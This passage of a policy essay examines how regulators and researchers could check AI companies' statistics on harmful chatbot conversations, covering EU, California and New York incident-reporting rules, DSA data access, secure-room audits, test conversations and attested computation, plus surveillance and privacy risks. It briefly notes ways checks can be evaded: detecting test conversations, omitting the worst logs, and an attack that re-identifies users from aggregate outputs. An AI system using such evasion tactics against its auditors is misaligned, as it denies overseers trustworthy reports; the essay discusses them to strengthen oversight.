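The same chapter requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of its model, and more on request, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. No such rule applies to real conversations, and independent evaluators get access to the model but not to the logs. The AI Office can therefore check a company's test scores against the sampled inputs and outputs, but would have to make a special demand to do the same for the 0.1%.

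California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Qualifying events include a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An incident in which a chatbot encouraged 1,000 delusions would probably not qualify. The public can't request the reports under the state's open-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State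 of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information. This protects users well, but readers can't tell from the count whether a rise comes from more real cases or more false alarms. The same is true of OpenAI's total of police referrals.

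New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts required. Those audits might have given someone independent a reason to check the companies' statements. The law may also face federal opposition, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Trump administration favours one federal law over separate state ones.

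### Can researchers get the data?

In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported no known case of an AI company making its users' conversations, or even privacy-protected information about them, widely available. A month later, in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) argued that lawmakers were regulating AI without knowing how people used it. Posts on social media are often public, so researchers can study them without a company's help, but conversations with a chatbot are private. Nicholas wanted companies with popular products to build ways of sharing usage data with researchers, and to weigh the data's value against the risk to users.

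In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose a larger role for governments, which would collect and connect information on where companies use AI models, what people do with them and what harm follows. Most of this information would be statistics. They consider analyzing chat logs the most privacy-sensitive part, and say that few people should see personal data, that sharing agreements should be clear to users, and that governments should make every effort to conceal or remove personal details.

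Both proposals have had limited results. The incident reports required by the EU and the two US states are part of what Stein and colleagues wanted, but nobody has to connect them to figures on ordinary use. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR ran studies through Clio. This is close to what Nicholas asked for, but the pilot was voluntary and Anthropic already knew all three groups.

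Anthropic gave those researchers independence in some respects. They chose the questions, and their contracts let them publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But the company also drew the samples, ran the software and decided which results to release. It removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. The suspicion may well have been right, but the Oxford team couldn't confirm it without seeing the conversations.

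Anthropic also warns against using cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in nearly all of them. It may also describe a correct answer as "overconfidence" just because it has no caveats. The accuracy figures published in 2024 covered only conversation topics, so they don't show how well Claude judges its own behaviour or a user's feelings. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

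European law could give researchers a right to data, so that access would not depend on a company's agreement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Its extra duties start in January 2027.

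The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the status of ordinary chats, which may not involve a web search, is unsettled. The act requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. If it does, the assessment could cover users' mental well-being as well as the quality of search results.

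Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they can collect data that is publicly accessible on the service, which is useful for studying social networks but of little help with private chats. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data that isn't public if they need it to study risks to society or how well the company reduces them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this second route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. A team could ask OpenAI for the error rates behind its mental health estimates, or for the conversations themselves. The regulator would have to decide whether the law covers the chats and what protection the people who wrote them need.

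Other researchers are collecting data without the companies' help. The AI Observatory, which Reuel helps to lead, combines seven existing datasets whose users had consented. According to Guo, it contains 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people using 52 models. This is enough data to question a company's account of common uses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), for instance, points out that recent company reports don't mention erotic content, though WildChat contains a great deal of it. The Observatory is too small for studying rare harms, because a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations would appear only about 25 times across all 52 models.

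The French government runs a site, compar:IA, where visitors chat with different models, and it publishes the conversations. *compar:IA* (2026) reports more than 300,000 visitors since October 2024. When the team asked people who had requested the data what they used it for, 32% said training models and 24% said research. A government that publishes conversations to add to public knowledge can't easily control how people use them.

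### Checking without publishing the conversations

A vetted auditor could read conversations in a secure room at the company, then leave with only the results. This is the most complete check, because the auditor can choose conversations and judge them again. Statistics offices have worked this way for decades. Researchers who use confidential US Census Bureau records in its secure data centres take an oath to protect them, and can go to prison if they break it. The lawyers and experts examining 20 million ChatGPT logs for the New York Times case work similarly under a court's protective order, though they are looking for copied articles rather than testing a safety claim. From 2027 OpenAI will need a yearly independent audit under the Digital Services Act, but whether it covers ordinary chats depends on the same unsettled question as the researchers' access.

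Using the secure room would intrude on users' privacy. To find the cases the classifier missed, the auditor would have to read the private conversations of up to 100,000 people who had done nothing to attract attention. The company would also have to exempt the audit sample from its usual deletion rules so that the conversations were still available.

An auditor can test a company's system without reading real conversations by writing artificial ones with known answers and running the system on them. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio this way, although they worked for the company that built it. METR similarly compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with the times developers had needed in an earlier study, and found that the two correlated. Such tests show that a system can recognise the cases someone thought to write, but they provide little evidence about how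 it handles real cases that nobody imagined.

The company also has to cooperate. If an auditor secretly sent 1,000 test conversations to a chatbot that handles 100 million a month, and the company sampled one in a hundred, about ten tests would be in the sample, far too few to notice in the totals. If the auditor could recognise those ten in the published output, an attacker like the one in *CLIOPATRA* could use the same method to expose a patient. The company could add the whole test batch to its sample, but only someone it can't influence should know which conversations are tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution only then.

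Outsiders can check a company's classifier by running it on public conversations and reading the text to see whether it labeled them correctly. In 2025 OpenAI published a set of classifiers it had used to look for signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, so outsiders can test them on conversations of their choice. Publishing them does little harm, because people who depend on a chatbot aren't trying to evade detection. A company would have more reason to keep a classifier for detecting poisoning plots secret, but it could let a few vetted researchers test it.

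This method proves how the classifier behaves on public data, but its errors may be quite different on private data. Among occasional users, for example, creative writing makes up 21.6% of WildChat but only 3.5% of Copilot. If a classifier mistook 1% of stories for real delusions, stories alone would produce a false-alarm rate of about 0.22% on WildChat and 0.04% on Copilot. An auditor who relied on WildChat would conclude that the company's reported rate of 0.1% could be explained entirely by false alarms, when more than half of it might be genuine. Conversely, in Anthropic's pilot, some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to its own users' conversations.

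Attested computation uses protected hardware to prove which program ran. It can show that a published total came from the stated program and that nobody changed the number afterwards. Google uses it in the private analytics system described earlier, but outsiders can't see the question put to the model about each upload. For an audit, the attestation would also have to cover that question and the classifier.

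Even then, the hardware would count only the conversations the company supplied. If the company left out the worst ones, the total would be wrong even though the proof was valid. To address this, the company could publish a fingerprint of each day's logs before anyone knows which study will use them, so that it couldn't quietly remove conversations later. But users must be able to delete their conversations, so the system would have to distinguish a user's deletions from the company's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists related questions as unsolved, including how several companies could analyse their logs together without showing them to one another.

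Attestation can confirm the count, and test conversations can reveal obvious failures of the classifier. Using both would leave the auditor in the secure room with fewer conversations to read, but a person would still need to read some real ones.

### Could an audit become surveillance?

A government that can inspect conversations to check a company can also learn what its citizens are saying. Police usually need a warrant to read one person's chats. If a regulator held a sample of a million conversations, other officials might ask it to search it for people who had discussed abortion, tax evasion or a protest. Less democratic governments could copy the law and cite Europe as the model.

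Governments have broken promises about such data before. Singapore's ministers said that TraceTogether, an app introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, when most residents were using the app, the government admitted that the police could obtain its data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case.

Stein and colleagues reply that AI companies already analyse chats to detect misuse, mostly by machine, and that an audit can follow the same practice. This is only a partial answer, because a government can arrest the nurse, which is worse than a company closing her account. She may accept Anthropic's software scoring her messages and still object to giving a ministry the same access.

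Checking a company doesn't require giving the state any conversations. The auditor can be an independent body that reports only whether the company's 0.1% figure is right. The law can forbid using what the auditor reads as evidence against users, but a later parliament could change that rule, so it is safer if the conversations never leave the company's building and the auditor never learns whose they are. These precautions would make it hard to use an audit to find people. They would also stop the auditor from following up a conversation that revealed a murder plan, so the law would have to say in advance whether that is an exception. If it is, the audit becomes another way for users to be reported to the police.

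### Is privacy a convenient excuse?

*Grounding AI Policy* says companies withhold information about usage partly to protect users and partly to keep it from competitors. If a company mentions only protecting users, outsiders can't tell how much concern about competitors influenced its decision.

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University shows how a company can misuse the privacy argument. The researchers were studying political adverts with data that volunteers had agreed to share through a browser extension. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission publicly replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

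But Facebook also had reason to be wary of researchers. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected it through a personality quiz. Academics can mishandle data, and leaked chats would harm users even if the company had shared them for a good cause.

Regulators and researchers can judge a company's refusal to give them access by comparing it with the access the company gives its own staff and suppliers. OpenAI lets hundreds of contractors read conversations to improve ChatGPT. It can reasonably object to giving outsiders copies, but it would struggle to explain why a vetted auditor working under stricter rules than those contractors would put users at unacceptable risk.

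It also helps to ask whether the information concerns users. OpenAI's mental health estimates, for example, omit the sample size and the detector's error rate, which would reveal nothing about any user.
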